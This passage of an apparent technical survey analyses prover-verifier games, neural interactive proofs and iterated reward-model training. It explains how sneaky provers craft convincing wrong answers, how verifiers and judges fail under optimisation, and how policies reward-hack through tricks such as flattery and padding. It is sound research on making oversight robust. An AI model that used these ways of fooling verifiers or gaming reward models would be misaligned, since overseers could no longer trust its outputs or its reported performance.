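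Faithfulness means that $\tau(s)$ has the same final answer as $s$. The translators' reward is

$$R_T = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,r\big(v(x,\tau(s)),\,f\big) + r\big(v(x,\tau'(s,y)),\,1-c(x,\tau'(s,y))\big)\big]$$

where $\tau'$ is the sneaky translator, $y$ is the correct answer, and $f$ is 1 if the faithful translation keeps the solver's answer. The function $r$ satisfies the same two conditions as in the original game, so suiting the role always comes before being convincing.

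Kim and Lee prove that the verifier-leading equilibria are exactly the protocols that are faithful, complete and sound. Soundness follows by the same argument as in the original game. Faithfulness follows from the order of priorities in the reward. If the translator changed the solver's answer on some problem, it could gain by restoring that answer, no matter how unconvincing the result.

When the solver is wrong, a faithful translator has to argue for the solver's wrong answer. A sound verifier gives that argument a score of zero, but the translator still earns more for it than for correcting the mistake, because any faithful translation earns more than any unfaithful one. Faithfulness concerns only the final answer, so the translator may replace the solver's reasoning entirely, and a faithful translation needn't show how the solver reached its conclusion.

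The reward used in training differs from the one in the theorem. For each problem, the translator writes four translations in each role, and Kim and Lee rescale the verifier's scores for those four to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A translation earns −2 if it is unfaithful or scores at or below the average. Any other translation earns its rescaled score if the solver was right, and the negative of that score if the solver was wrong.

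The sign change seems meant to stop the translator from making wrong answers look very convincing, but it gives the translator no incentive to make the solver's errors conspicuous. Among four numbers, a rescaled score can't exceed about 1.73, so an above-average argument for a wrong answer gets at worst about −1.73, while a below-average one gets −2. The reward for a wrong answer is highest when the argument is slightly more convincing than usual.

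Kim and Lee used the same open models as when they repeated the ordinary game: Llama 2 for the solver and translators, and the smaller Qwen2 for the verifier. They trained on 16,000 school word problems, half for the verifier and half for the other models, and ran eight rounds. The sneaky translator took longer to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, which suggests the verifier had become more robust. Accuracy on 1,024 test problems was as follows.

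| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Prover from the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator preserved the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the system kept almost all of the solver's accuracy. This was fairly easy because the translator's prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The ordinary game did much worse here than in the original experiment, losing almost 35 percentage points of accuracy. Kim and Lee note that part of the difference could come from their prover having no room to reason privately before writing its solution. If so, a private scratchpad might prevent much of the loss without a separate translator.

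The table also omits the share of problems for which the system gives a correct answer and the verifier accepts it. Without that figure, we can't tell whether the tax has gone. It could reappear if the solver finds a correct answer by reasoning that no translator can make simple enough for the verifier. That answer would still count towards the 56.9%, but a user who relies on the verifier would reject it.

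Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. They observe that the translations became shorter and more structured over the rounds. In one of their samples, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The translation from before the game includes the whole calculation at length, ending with 42 + 126 = 168. The one from round 8 includes the steps that give 42 and 126, omits the addition, and ends with the answer 168. The sneaky translation from the same round has essentially the same two steps but ends with the answer 126.

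A reader can tell those two solutions apart only by noticing what the question asks and doing the last step in their head. That is easy here. One sample shows little about the rest, but this one illustrates how a solution can become shorter without becoming easier to check. A verifier that can add 42 and 126 doesn't need the missing line, so its score may not discourage the translator from leaving it out. The solver was also wrong on 43% of the test problems, and on nearly all of those the faithful translator wrote a tidy solution with a wrong answer. A human study of this method would mainly have to measure whether people notice these wrong answers.

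### Do explanations that help models help people?

Later studies have compared people with model raters more directly, though using explanations from models that had not been trained against a verifier. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates and three language models whether the answers in 40 solutions to competition mathematics problems were correct. Sometimes the raters saw only the question and the answer, and sometimes they also saw the reasoning given to justify the answer.

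| Rater | Accuracy with answer only | Accuracy with justification |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, answering at once | 0.550 | 0.848 |
| Language models, with a short scratchpad | 0.850 | 0.908 |
| Students | 0.836 | 0.809 |

The evidence that the justifications greatly helped the models but not the students is weaker than it looks on both counts. The researchers chose the 40 solutions so that quick model verdicts on the bare answers would be right for half of them. The models' score of 0.550 is therefore low largely by design, and some of the rise to 0.848 would probably have appeared with any second test. The students gave only 152 judgments in each condition, and the difference between 0.836 and 0.809 amounts to about four judgments, so a real benefit of several percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

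The scratchpad row suggests why the results differ. With a scratchpad to reason in, the models did as well from the answer alone as they had with the justification and no scratchpad. The students, who had passed a mathematics test to take part, could also work out most of the answers. An explanation helps raters who can't otherwise check the answer. The OpenAI contractors, who had 45 seconds, couldn't, and neither could people judging models much more capable than they are.

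When both saw the justification, the models and the students agreed moderately well about which answers were correct (Cohen's κ was about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This somewhat supports using a small model as a stand-in for a reader. However, Zhu and colleagues measured agreement on ordinary solutions, while training pushes a prover towards solutions that the model rates highly. Models and people may disagree on exactly those solutions, for the same reason that a judge with high test accuracy can fail once a policy is optimised against it.

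Zhu and colleagues then used only model raters to study what makes errors easier to detect. They divided answers into four groups, by whether the answer was correct and whether a rater had judged it correctly without the justification. Their measure averages raters' accuracy across the groups with equal weight, so a rater can't score well by trusting a model that is usually right. Training on people's preferences made some errors harder to detect. When raters without a justification had accepted a wrong answer in school mathematics, raters who saw the justification correctly rejected the answer 71.7% of the time before preference training and 60.2% after it.

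They also had a model rewrite justifications in one of three styles (numbered, more formal or simpler), a task similar to that of Kim and Lee's translator. On school mathematics, every style lowered the measure for all three models tested, by up to 0.08. Rewriting helped only when it added information. When the rewriter could compare a solution with other attempts at the same problem and mark where they disagreed, the measure rose by 0.02 to 0.08 on the two mathematics sets. A translator trained against a verifier may do better than one following a style prompt, but these results are a reason not to assume that a clearer layout exposes mistakes.

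Legibility to weak models also involves more than one property. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) cut off the written reasoning of 12 models at various points and had much smaller models continue from there. A model scores well if the small models often reach the right answer from its partial reasoning. The most accurate of the 12 models ranked eleventh on this measure.

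On competition mathematics, the measure predicted how reliably a small monitor flagged faulty reasoning. For errors the researchers had injected, the correlation between a model's score and the monitor's precision was 0.90, and 0.84 after they controlled for length. On graduate-level science questions, the correlation fell from 0.77 to −0.09 after they controlled for length, so the apparent relationship there came from length. Roytburg and colleagues attribute the difference between the two subjects to facts that the small monitors didn't know and couldn't derive from the reasoning. They did not test human readers, whose knowledge would have different gaps.

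Text that is good for training a small model can be unpleasant for people to read. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned models on four kinds of reasoning and asked 100 people to rate them, with 25 people rating each kind. DeepSeek R1's long raw reasoning produced the best-performing models, but people rated it the least interpretable, at 3.39 out of 5, and gave it a score of 4.59 for mental effort. These ratings measure how readable people found the reasoning, not whether they could find errors in it. Training a small model on a text is also quite different from having a verifier read it once and give a verdict.

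A more favourable result comes from a task that the model and people both performed. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025), researchers tuned short descriptions of birds so that a "listener" network could identify the species. People then chose among five species from the descriptions alone. The paper reports that descriptions that worked for the network also worked for people. However, the researchers had picked the five species on which the network listeners did best, which favours that conclusion, and none of the descriptions was designed to mislead.

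## Neural interactive proofs: when a leading verifier is still not sound

The theorem that a leading verifier is sound assumes that a perfect verifier exists, but few tasks outside mathematics offer one. Hammond and Adam-Day show in Proposition 7 that if even the best available verifier sometimes errs, being a verifier-leading equilibrium in the one-message game of Anil and colleagues is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a valid proof system. As before, a system is valid if its completeness error and soundness error add up to less than 1.

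The 2021 theorem avoids this problem by requiring the perfect verifier $v^*$ to be deterministic. A deterministic verifier facing a deterministic prover gets a given claim either right every time or wrong every time, so each of its two errors is 0 or 1, and their sum is less than 1 only if both are 0. A randomized verifier can be valid with a soundness error of one half, and for some tasks there may be no better verifier.

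### The counterexample

Hammond and Adam-Day use four claims, numbered 0 to 3, and the odd-numbered ones are true. The prover has three strategies. Under Parity, it sends 1 for odd claims and 0 for even ones. Under Literal, it sends the claim's number. Folded is the same as Literal except that the prover sends 1 for claim 3.

| Claim | Right answer | Parity sends | Folded sends | Literal sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
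| 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | no | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | yes | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The verifier mixes a rule that accepts messages 1 and 2, a rule that accepts 0 and 1, and a rule that accepts everything. Suppose it gives these rules weights of 5/8, 3/8 and 0. It then always accepts message 1, accepts message 2 with probability 5/8 and message 0 with probability 3/8, and never accepts message 3.

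With Parity, this verifier accepts both true claims every time. On false claims, the best any strategy can do is get claim 2 accepted with probability 5/8. The errors are therefore 0 and 5/8, and the pair is valid. But it is not an equilibrium, because the prover gains by switching to Folded, which raises its chance of getting claim 2 accepted from 3/8 to 5/8 and changes nothing else. If claims 0, 1 and 2 each come up 20% of the time, the switch cuts the prover's loss from 0.57 to 0.42 bits.

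That half of the proposition is less alarming than it sounds, because the same verifier also forms a valid system with Folded. Validity requires a prover that can convince the verifier of true claims, however hard or little it tries to convince the verifier of false ones, whereas at an equilibrium the prover must deceive as well as it can.

The other half would matter more, because it means that a leading verifier can end up invalid. But its printed proof doesn't work. The proof relies on an equilibrium in which the prover plays Literal and the verifier often rejects claim 1. But every strategy sends message 1 for claim 1, and all three rules accept that message. The prover also has no reason to play Literal, because Folded matches it on claims 0 to 2 and gets claim 3 accepted every time. Solving the game again from its definitions gives a different equilibrium, in which the verifier puts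 half its weight on each of the first two rules. Its errors are 0 and 1/2, so this equilibrium is valid.

The claim itself is still correct, as another small example (not from the paper) shows. Suppose there are four kinds of claim, the prover truthfully names the kind, and the verifier mixes three rules.

| Kind of claim | Share of claims | Right answer | "Catch A" | "Catch B" | "Catch both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
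| A | 45% | no | right | wrong | right |
| B | 45% | no | wrong | right | right |
| C | 5% | no | right | right | wrong |
| D | 5% | yes | right | right | wrong |

An equal mix of "catch A" and "catch B" accepts every true claim and wrongly accepts claims of kinds A and B half the time. Its errors are 0 and 1/2, so it is valid, and its average log loss is 0.9 bits. A leading verifier does best by committing to a mix that gives "catch both" a weight of 0.8 and the other rules 0.1 each, which cuts the loss to about 0.37 bits. This mix rejects 80% of the true claims and accepts 80% of the claims of kind C. These errors add up to 1.6, which is worse than tossing a coin.

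When a perfect rule exists, the average loss is zero only if the verifier is right about every claim, so minimising the average also minimises the worst error. When no perfect rule exists, the verifier must make errors on some claims, and the average loss is lowest when those claims are rare.

### Average error and repeated attempts

A low average error is also little protection against a prover that can keep trying. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 0.1% of attempts, and that attempts are independent. The probability that a prover succeeds at least once in 1,000 attempts is

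$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

A verifier that rejects 99.9% of false claims will more likely than not accept at least one in 1,000 independent attempts, and a language model can write 1,000 answers in a few minutes. Assuming independence also favours the verifier, because an optimised prover learns from its failures.

Two very different verifiers can have the same average loss of 0.1%. One might accept each false claim with probability 0.001, while the other always accepts one false claim in a thousand and rejects the rest. Their worst-case losses are then 0.001 and 1. Repeating checks helps only the first verifier. If it accepts a claim only when three independent runs of the check all succeed, a false claim gets through once in a billion attempts, and the probability that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is about one in a million. The second verifier accepts the same false claim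 however many times it repeats the check.

Questioning a prover over several rounds relies on the same multiplication. In *Trust but Verify*, a false claim survives $T$ rounds with probability at most $q^T$, where $q$ is its chance of passing a single round. With $q = 0.5$, ten rounds would reduce this bound to about 0.1%. The bound requires $q$ to stay below 1 in every round, whatever happened in the earlier ones. A verifier that lacks the knowledge to notice a flaw will probably keep missing it, which fits the collapse the paper reports on very hard questions.

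### Several rounds and worst-case losses

Hammond and Adam-Day repair the game in two ways. They let the verifier question the prover over several rounds before it gives a verdict, and they replace average losses with worst-case ones. Let $\ell(x)$ be the probability that the verifier's final verdict on claim $x$ is wrong. The losses are

$$\mathcal{L}^p = \max_{x\ \text{true}} \ell(x) - \max_{x\ \text{false}} \ell(x) \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}^v = \max_{x\ \text{true}} \ell(x) + \max_{x\ \text{false}} \ell(x)$$

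The verifier's loss is the sum of its largest error on a true claim and its largest error on a false one. Like the verifier, the prover gains when the verifier accepts a true claim, but it also gains when the verifier accepts a false one. In the example with four kinds of claim, the new loss is 0.5 for the equal mix of "catch A" and "catch B" and 1.6 for the mostly "catch both" mix, so a leading verifier now chooses the equal mix, which is valid.

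Hammond and Adam-Day prove in Theorem 8 that if a valid proof system exists, then the valid systems are exactly the approximate verifier-leading equilibria of this game. In an approximate equilibrium, each player may fall short of its best possible loss by some tolerance, and the proof depends on how they choose the tolerances. The verifier's tolerance is 1 minus the lowest loss it could guarantee itself. A verifier that falls short by less than this has a loss below 1, so its two errors add up to less than 1, which is the definition of validity. For the converse, they suppose that the prover in a valid system could gain more than its own tolerance by changing its strategy, and derive that the errors would total at least 1, which contradicts validity.

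The result assumes less than the 2021 theorem, needing only a verifier whose errors total less than 1, but it also guarantees less. If the best possible verifier has errors totalling 0.1, the tolerance is 0.9, and a verifier that rejects true claims 1% of the time and accepts some false claim 98% of the time still counts as being at equilibrium. Such a weak standard is enough in classical theory because repeated runs widen any gap between true and false claims, but distinguishing a 99% acceptance rate from a 98% one takes several thousand independent runs. A developer would want a verifier much closer to the optimum than the theorem requires.

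Worst-case losses are also hard to train on. Only one true claim and one false claim determine the loss at any moment, so the rest of the data provides no training signal. When the inputs are programs, for example, nobody can search all of them for the one on which a verifier does worst.

### When ordinary training is enough

Developers would prefer to minimise average error on a dataset and get a small worst-case error as a by-product. Proposition 9 gives two conditions under which this works. First, with enough data, the largest error on the dataset must be close to the largest error on any input. Second, the strategies that minimise average error on the dataset must also come close to the smallest worst-case error achievable on it.

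Hammond and Adam-Day describe a setting in which both conditions hold. Similar inputs must have similar errors, and errors close to the worst one must be reasonably common. Let $\phi(\tau)$ be the share of inputs whose error is guaranteed to lie within $\tau$ of the worst. Let $W$ be the worst-case error after ordinary training and $W^*$ the best achievable. Rearranging their bound, and leaving out a term that shrinks with more data, gives

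$$W \le \frac{W^*}{\phi(\tau)} + \tau$$

If $W^*$ is 0.01 and half of all inputs have errors within 0.05 of the worst, then training on average error gives a worst-case error of at most 0.07. If only one input in a thousand is that bad, the bound exceeds 10, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Training on average error is therefore safe when the worst failures are common enough to show up in the average, but the result doesn't cover the rare failures that worry people most. The exception is when $W^* = 0$, as with the perfect verifier in the 2021 theorem, because the first term of the bound is then zero however rare the failures are.

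The requirement that similar inputs have similar errors is doubtful for text and code. In the dataset Hammond and Adam-Day built for their code experiment, the median bug is a seven-character edit. A verifier that accepts both a correct program and its buggy near-copy has an error of 0 on the correct program and 1 on the buggy one. Hammond and Adam-Day present the proposition only as a rough indication of when average training might suffice.

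Proposition 10 replaces the search for the worst input with a third player, an adversary. The adversary picks one true claim and one false claim, and its loss falls as the verifier's errors on them rise. The other players' losses use the errors on those two claims instead of the maxima. The verifier commits first, the prover second and the adversary last, and the equilibria match those of the original game.

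The equivalence requires an adversary that can produce any input and always finds the worst one. A trained adversary would find only the inputs its training led it to. The adversary also has to supply one true claim and one false one, so somebody must know which is which. For code, a developer can insert a bug and run tests to confirm that the program now fails, but few other tasks make labelled hard cases so easy to produce.

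### Computing the equilibrium

Even with the right losses, somebody has to find weights for the verifier that are good once the prover has replied to them. The leader's gradient includes the derivative of the prover's best reply. If $\theta_v$ and $\theta_p$ are the weights of the verifier and the prover, and $r$ is that reply, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial \theta_v} = -H^{-1} M \qquad \text{with}\quad H = \frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}^p}{\partial \theta_p^2}, \quad M = \frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}^p}{\partial \theta_p\,\partial \theta_v}$$

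This follows because the prover's own gradient is zero at a best reply. A small change in the verifier's weights makes that gradient non-zero, by an amount that depends on $M$, and the prover's weights have to change until the gradient is zero again. How far they change depends on the curvature of the prover's loss, given by the Hessian $H$. For a prover with a billion weights, $H$ has $10^{18}$ entries. In a large network, $H$ may also have no inverse, because many changes to the weights hardly affect the loss.

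The method mentioned earlier that needs less computation, Learning with Opponent Learning Awareness, replaces the inverse with the prover's learning rate, so the verifier in effect anticipates one training step by the prover instead of its full reply. Hammond and Adam-Day note that this method may not converge. Combining it with a simpler look-ahead method does lead to convergence, but only when training starts near a stable point.

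The convergence result for the full gradient is also local. The equilibrium it describes only requires the prover's reply to be the best among nearby weights, whereas soundness must hold against every prover in the class, including those that attack in a completely different way. A local equilibrium could therefore be stable throughout training, and its verifier could still fail against a prover trained from a different starting point.

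One way to avoid the problem is to give up soundness against every prover. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) treats the model that writes the reasoning as fixed and learns a verifier for it. It analyzes soundness and completeness errors separately because they affect the combined system differently. Fixing the model makes the learning problem much easier, but the result no longer applies if that model changes, as it would if it were trained on the verifier's score.

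### What each protocol can check

The theory is clearer about what a protocol could achieve with ideal players. Hammond and Adam-Day compare protocols by the class of problems each can verify when the provers have unlimited computing power and the verifier runs in polynomial time.

| Protocol | Provers | Messages | Problems it can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message (the 2021 game) | one | one | NP |
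| Merlin–Arthur classifier | one helpful, one hostile | one | MA |
| Debate | two, arguing opposite sides | several | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | one | several | PSPACE |
| Multi-prover version | two, with the same goal | several | NEXP |

NP is the class that includes the bus tour problem. MA also has short proofs, but the verifier may toss coins and occasionally be wrong. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. In NEXP, the proof may be exponentially long, so the verifier could never read all of it. Each class in this list contains the ones before it, although nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than NP.

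Two provers with the same goal help because the verifier can question them separately, as detectives do with two suspects. The provers may agree on a story in advance, and even share random numbers, but they can't communicate during the questioning. To defend a false story, they have to give consistent answers without seeing each other's questions. Hammond and Adam-Day prove a version of Theorem 8 for this game in which the two provers coordinate their strategies. This suits language models because two copies of one model start out perfectly coordinated, though it is harder to guarantee that the copies can't communicate.

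"Neural Interactive Proofs" also describes versions in which the verifier learns nothing from the exchange except the verdict. These add one model that tries to extract extra information and another that tries to imitate the conversation without access to the prover. They could be used to stop a user from copying a model by questioning it.

The table describes what ideal players could do with each protocol, and a protocol that is more powerful for ideal players may be harder to learn. The PSPACE entry for a single prover also assumes that the claim is about an explicit computation, but many claims depend on consulting an outside source, such as a database or a person. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that the classical single-prover result doesn't extend to computations that consult such sources, whereas the result for debate does. Verification is difficult when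 the output depends on every outside answer being correct, because the verifier then has to check them all.

Chen and colleagues recover single-prover proofs for computations that are robust, meaning that the output stays the same if a small fraction of the outside answers change. The verifier can then check a random sample of the answers. If a wrong output requires falsifying more than 1% of them, a sample of 460 has less than a 1% chance of missing all the false ones, whether the computation used ten thousand answers or ten million. In the full protocol, a dishonest prover can also lie about which questions the computation asked, so the prover must send checksums of its questions and answers before it learns which ones the verifier will inspect. They designed these protocols by hand and proved them sound, in some cases against provers with unlimited computing power, so soundness doesn't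 depend on training reaching an equilibrium.

### Bounds from measured errors

Merlin–Arthur classifiers take a more empirical approach. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that for many classification tasks, no strategy is perfectly sound and complete when the evidence has to be short. They therefore measure the two errors on test data and work out what follows from them. A helpful prover called Merlin and a hostile one called Morgana each show the verifier, Arthur, a piece of the input. Suppose Arthur misclassifies or declines to classify a share $\epsilon_c$ of inputs when Merlin picks the evidence, and names the wrong class for a share $\epsilon_s$ when Morgana does. The probability that a random input containing Merlin's evidence belongs to the class he was arguing for is then at least

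$$1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s/\alpha}{1-\epsilon_c+\kappa\,\epsilon_s/(\alpha B)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is Morgana's strength relative to Merlin's, as before, and $B$ measures how unequal the classes are in size. The new quantity, $\kappa$, accounts for datasets like the following. The first class has six images of one fish each and one image of six fruits, and the second has six images of one fruit each and one image of six fish. Every fish and fruit appears once in each class, so no single one indicates the class. Merlin can still point to a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur will go wrong on only two of the 14 images, whatever Morgana does. In this dataset $\kappa$ is 6.

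With equal classes, equally strong provers, a completeness error of 2% and a soundness error of 1%, the guarantee is 97% for $\kappa = 1$, 92% for $\kappa = 6$ and 47% for $\kappa = 100$. $\kappa$ is difficult to calculate for a realistic dataset. Its known upper limit is the number of possible pieces of evidence in one input, which for fixed-size patches of an image is roughly the number of pixels. The bound is still unusual because it starts from measurable errors. It covers the average quality of the evidence, so it does not rule out a rare input on which Arthur is always fooled.

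### Experiments with graphs and buggy programs

Hammond and Adam-Day tested several protocols on two tasks. The first was the graph-comparison task described earlier, run with ten random seeds on 10,000 pairs of graphs of 7 to 11 nodes. They gave the verifier's graph network two layers and the prover's five. Each layer adds information to a node from one step further away in the graph, so a shallow network can't detect some differences without help.

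Debate and questioning two provers helped no more than the one-message game had, but verifiers that could question a single prover learned to classify valid instances almost perfectly. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task's simple solution, in which the verifier picks a random node in one graph and asks the prover for its counterpart in the other. A verifier in the one-message game can't ask questions, and having two provers makes this solution harder to learn.

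A comparison across verifier sizes gives better evidence. At each size, some verifiers talked to a trained prover and others received random messages. The trained prover helped most when the verifier was too small to solve the task alone but large enough to solve it with help, which is the situation interactive proofs are meant for.

The second task was to decide whether a Python program met its written specification. Hammond and Adam-Day took 4,877 programming problems with human solutions, had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into a copy of each solution, and confirmed that the altered program failed at least one test. They used GPT-4o for the provers and the smaller GPT-4o-mini for the verifiers, and trained both through eight rounds of expert iteration. In each round, they sampled conversations, kept those that earned the model a reward, and fine-tuned the model on them.

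Every protocol beat a verifier trained alone, and the best two, in which the verifier questions either one prover or two, raised accuracy by about 11%. Part of that gain comes from a weak baseline. The verifier trained alone began by rejecting most programs, and expert iteration made this worse because it kept only correct verdicts, most of which were rejections. Hammond and Adam-Day then tried a variant that replaced the verifier's verdict with the true label in 80% of conversations at first, and eventually in none. This made the verifier trained alone much more accurate but changed the average accuracy of the interactive protocols little, so the benefit of talking to a prover was smaller against a properly trained baseline.

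Debate suffered from the same bias towards rejection. The prover arguing against a program has to point to only one bug, while its opponent has to defend every line. Hammond and Adam-Day approximated worst-case performance by running each test item ten times and counting the share of items on which the verifier was wrong every time. Under the variant training, debate did much better on this measure.

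Most protocols reduced that share well below the lone verifier's, and questioning two provers reduced it most. But Theorem 8 concerns the worst item. If a verifier is wrong about even one program every time, one of its errors is 1, and the system isn't valid. The variant training lowered the share for every protocol, so every protocol still had such items under ordinary expert iteration. Ten runs can't distinguish an error of 1 from one of 0.9, but a valid system can't have many errors of 0.9 either.

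The two tasks also differ in what the verifier can learn by asking questions. If it asks for the counterpart of a node, it gets a node it can inspect, but if it asks whether a program handles negative numbers correctly, it gets another claim. In one published conversation recorded after training, the verifier asked four questions about a program that looks for the run of numbers with the largest product. The prover answered each with a general assurance that the code handled the case, and the verifier accepted the program. More rounds help only if a false answer is likely to conflict with something the verifier can check.

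Neither experiment used the training methods that the theory requires. The graph networks were trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with each player improving its own average reward, and the language models were trained with expert iteration. No verifier was trained on a worst-case loss or with a gradient that accounted for how the prover would respond. Hammond and Adam-Day list this among the limits of their work, and their 2025 slides say that training algorithms still need much progress. They also scored each verifier only with the prover it had trained alongside. Training a new prover against a frozen verifier would have been a harder test of soundness.

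## Reward models and language-model judges trained against the policies that exploit them

The closest existing system to a value judge is a reward model that developers retrain as policies learn to exploit it. It scores ordinary answers by how much people would like them, usually without a correct answer to compare against.

### How far a policy can push a fixed judge

Research on this still starts from the curves that Gao and colleagues measured in 2022 for a judge that never changes. The large reward model that stood in for people had 6 billion parameters, and the judges that learned from it had between 3 million and 3 billion. They chose the parabola for picking the best of $n$ answers from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then held up to $n = 60{,}000$. Reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights instead of filtering its answers, gave a different curve:

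$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

As before, $R$ is true quality relative to the starting policy and $d$ is the distance from it. Quality peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d^*$, and falls back to its starting level at about $2.7d^*$.

Larger judges had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between the judge's score and true quality was about the same. Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating this mildly reassuring result, because their policies were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and they expect the curves may break down for policies that can. Their setup also leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what they want.

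They had no clean law for how much the amount of training data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. Suppose the judge learns from $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers, and the policy may move at most a Kullback–Leibler divergence $K$ from where it started (so $K$ corresponds to $d^2$). If the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain in true quality is at most

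$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The second term has a simple explanation. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the best of $N$ draws from a bell curve lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. A policy that picks an answer outside the data is guessing.

Because of the logarithm, collecting more of the same data does little to fix a judge. If $p$ is 1, going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth, smaller judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. They conclude that developers should let $K$ grow in step with $\log(pM)$, since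 a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

However, the theorem assumes that whoever chose the pairs knew nothing about the answers' quality, and that one answer's quality carries no information about another's. Adversarial training violates both assumptions by design. It selects answers because the judge overrates them, and it helps only if a judge that learns to reject one exploit also rejects similar ones.

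### Who leads when people train a reward model

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes learning from human feedback as a Stackelberg game. The designer leads by choosing a reward model $r$ and a penalty $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ above) for moving away from a reference policy. The policy optimiser follows with the best response

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

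On this view, reward hacking happens when the follower exploits a bad commitment. This makes it a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules so that self-interested players produce the outcome the rule-maker wants.

The penalty is part of the leader's commitment. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference, so the judge has to be sound only against nearby policies. This is an easy way to get a little soundness, but it also limits how much the policy can improve. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't measurably raise the true quality reached at a given distance from the reference.

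The Stackelberg game in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is between two policies, and the judge is not a player. The leader writes an answer, and the follower sees it and writes one that should beat it. A preference function that neither policy can change determines which answer wins. The method may well produce better policies, but it doesn't make the preference function harder to exploit.

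A judge acting as a Stackelberg leader would choose its weights by how well it does once the policy has finished adapting. *Oracles & Followers* (2022), a paper on Stackelberg equilibria in reinforcement learning, describes a small game in which the follower quickly learns its reply to a strategy that gives the leader a medium payoff, but is slow to learn its reply to one that gives the leader a high payoff. A leader that collects rewards while the follower is still learning doesn't reliably find the high-payoff strategy.

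Judges that update every few steps may have the same problem. A strict standard that a policy needs thousands of steps to meet can look worse, on early answers, than a lax one that it meets at once. A flaw that the policy takes a long time to find goes unpenalised if the judge's training ends first. *Oracles & Followers* adds that counting the learning period is a legitimate aim if real followers need time to adjust. That might be good enough for a judge that will face only one short training run, but a judge that many people will optimise against for years needs to be trained on how policies behave after they have adapted to it.

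None of the training methods below is patient in this sense. They all respond to exploits that some policy has already found. They differ mainly in which policy finds them and what happens after the judge's last update.

### Fresh labels every round

The simplest response to over-optimisation is to collect new labels on the current policy's answers, retrain the judge and start again. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve for reinforcement learning implies if the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new judge for each:

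$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

For a fixed total distance, the rounds add $\beta d\log k$ to true quality. If the policy may also go further, the formula predicts a peak $k$ times as far away and $k$ times as high, because each round repeats the first round's gain. Gao and colleagues say this can hold only up to some number of rounds.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied over-optimisation across four rounds of RLHF. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human labellers, the policy had 410 million parameters, and the judges had 70 or 160 million. Each round added labels on 1,000 instructions. The judges became more robust each round, but for most methods the gains shrank after three rounds. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round with every design tested.

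The handling of old data mattered most. Wolf and colleagues compared judges trained on only the latest labels, on a sample from all rounds, and on everything collected so far, and the last did far better. The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Restarting from the original policy was safe but lost earlier progress, while policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

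A toy example (not from the paper) helps explain why old data is valuable. Suppose a policy can get undeserved approval in two ways, flattery and padding. The judge is small, so it can catch more of one only by catching less of the other. It catches a share $s$ of flattering answers and a share $1-s$ of padded ones.

The latest policy flatters, so a judge retrained on that policy's answers alone moves to $s = 1$. The next policy pads, and every padded answer gets through. Retraining on those moves the judge to $s = 0$, which makes flattery safe again. The judge does perfectly on each training set and fails completely against each new policy, and the two can go round like this indefinitely. If instead the judge trains on equal amounts of flattery and padding, its log loss is

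$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log s - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-s)$$

which is smallest at $s = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The judge then catches half of the answers whichever trick the policy uses, and the policy gains nothing by switching.

A larger judge might be able to catch both tricks all the time, but it would still need the old examples, because it can forget how to recognise flattery once flattery disappears from the training data. OpenAI's iterative training on convincingness alone also keeps solutions from earlier rounds in the verifier's data. But past exploits can't cover a trick that no policy has used yet, and ordinary policies may take a long time to find one by chance.

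### An attacker that looks for disagreement

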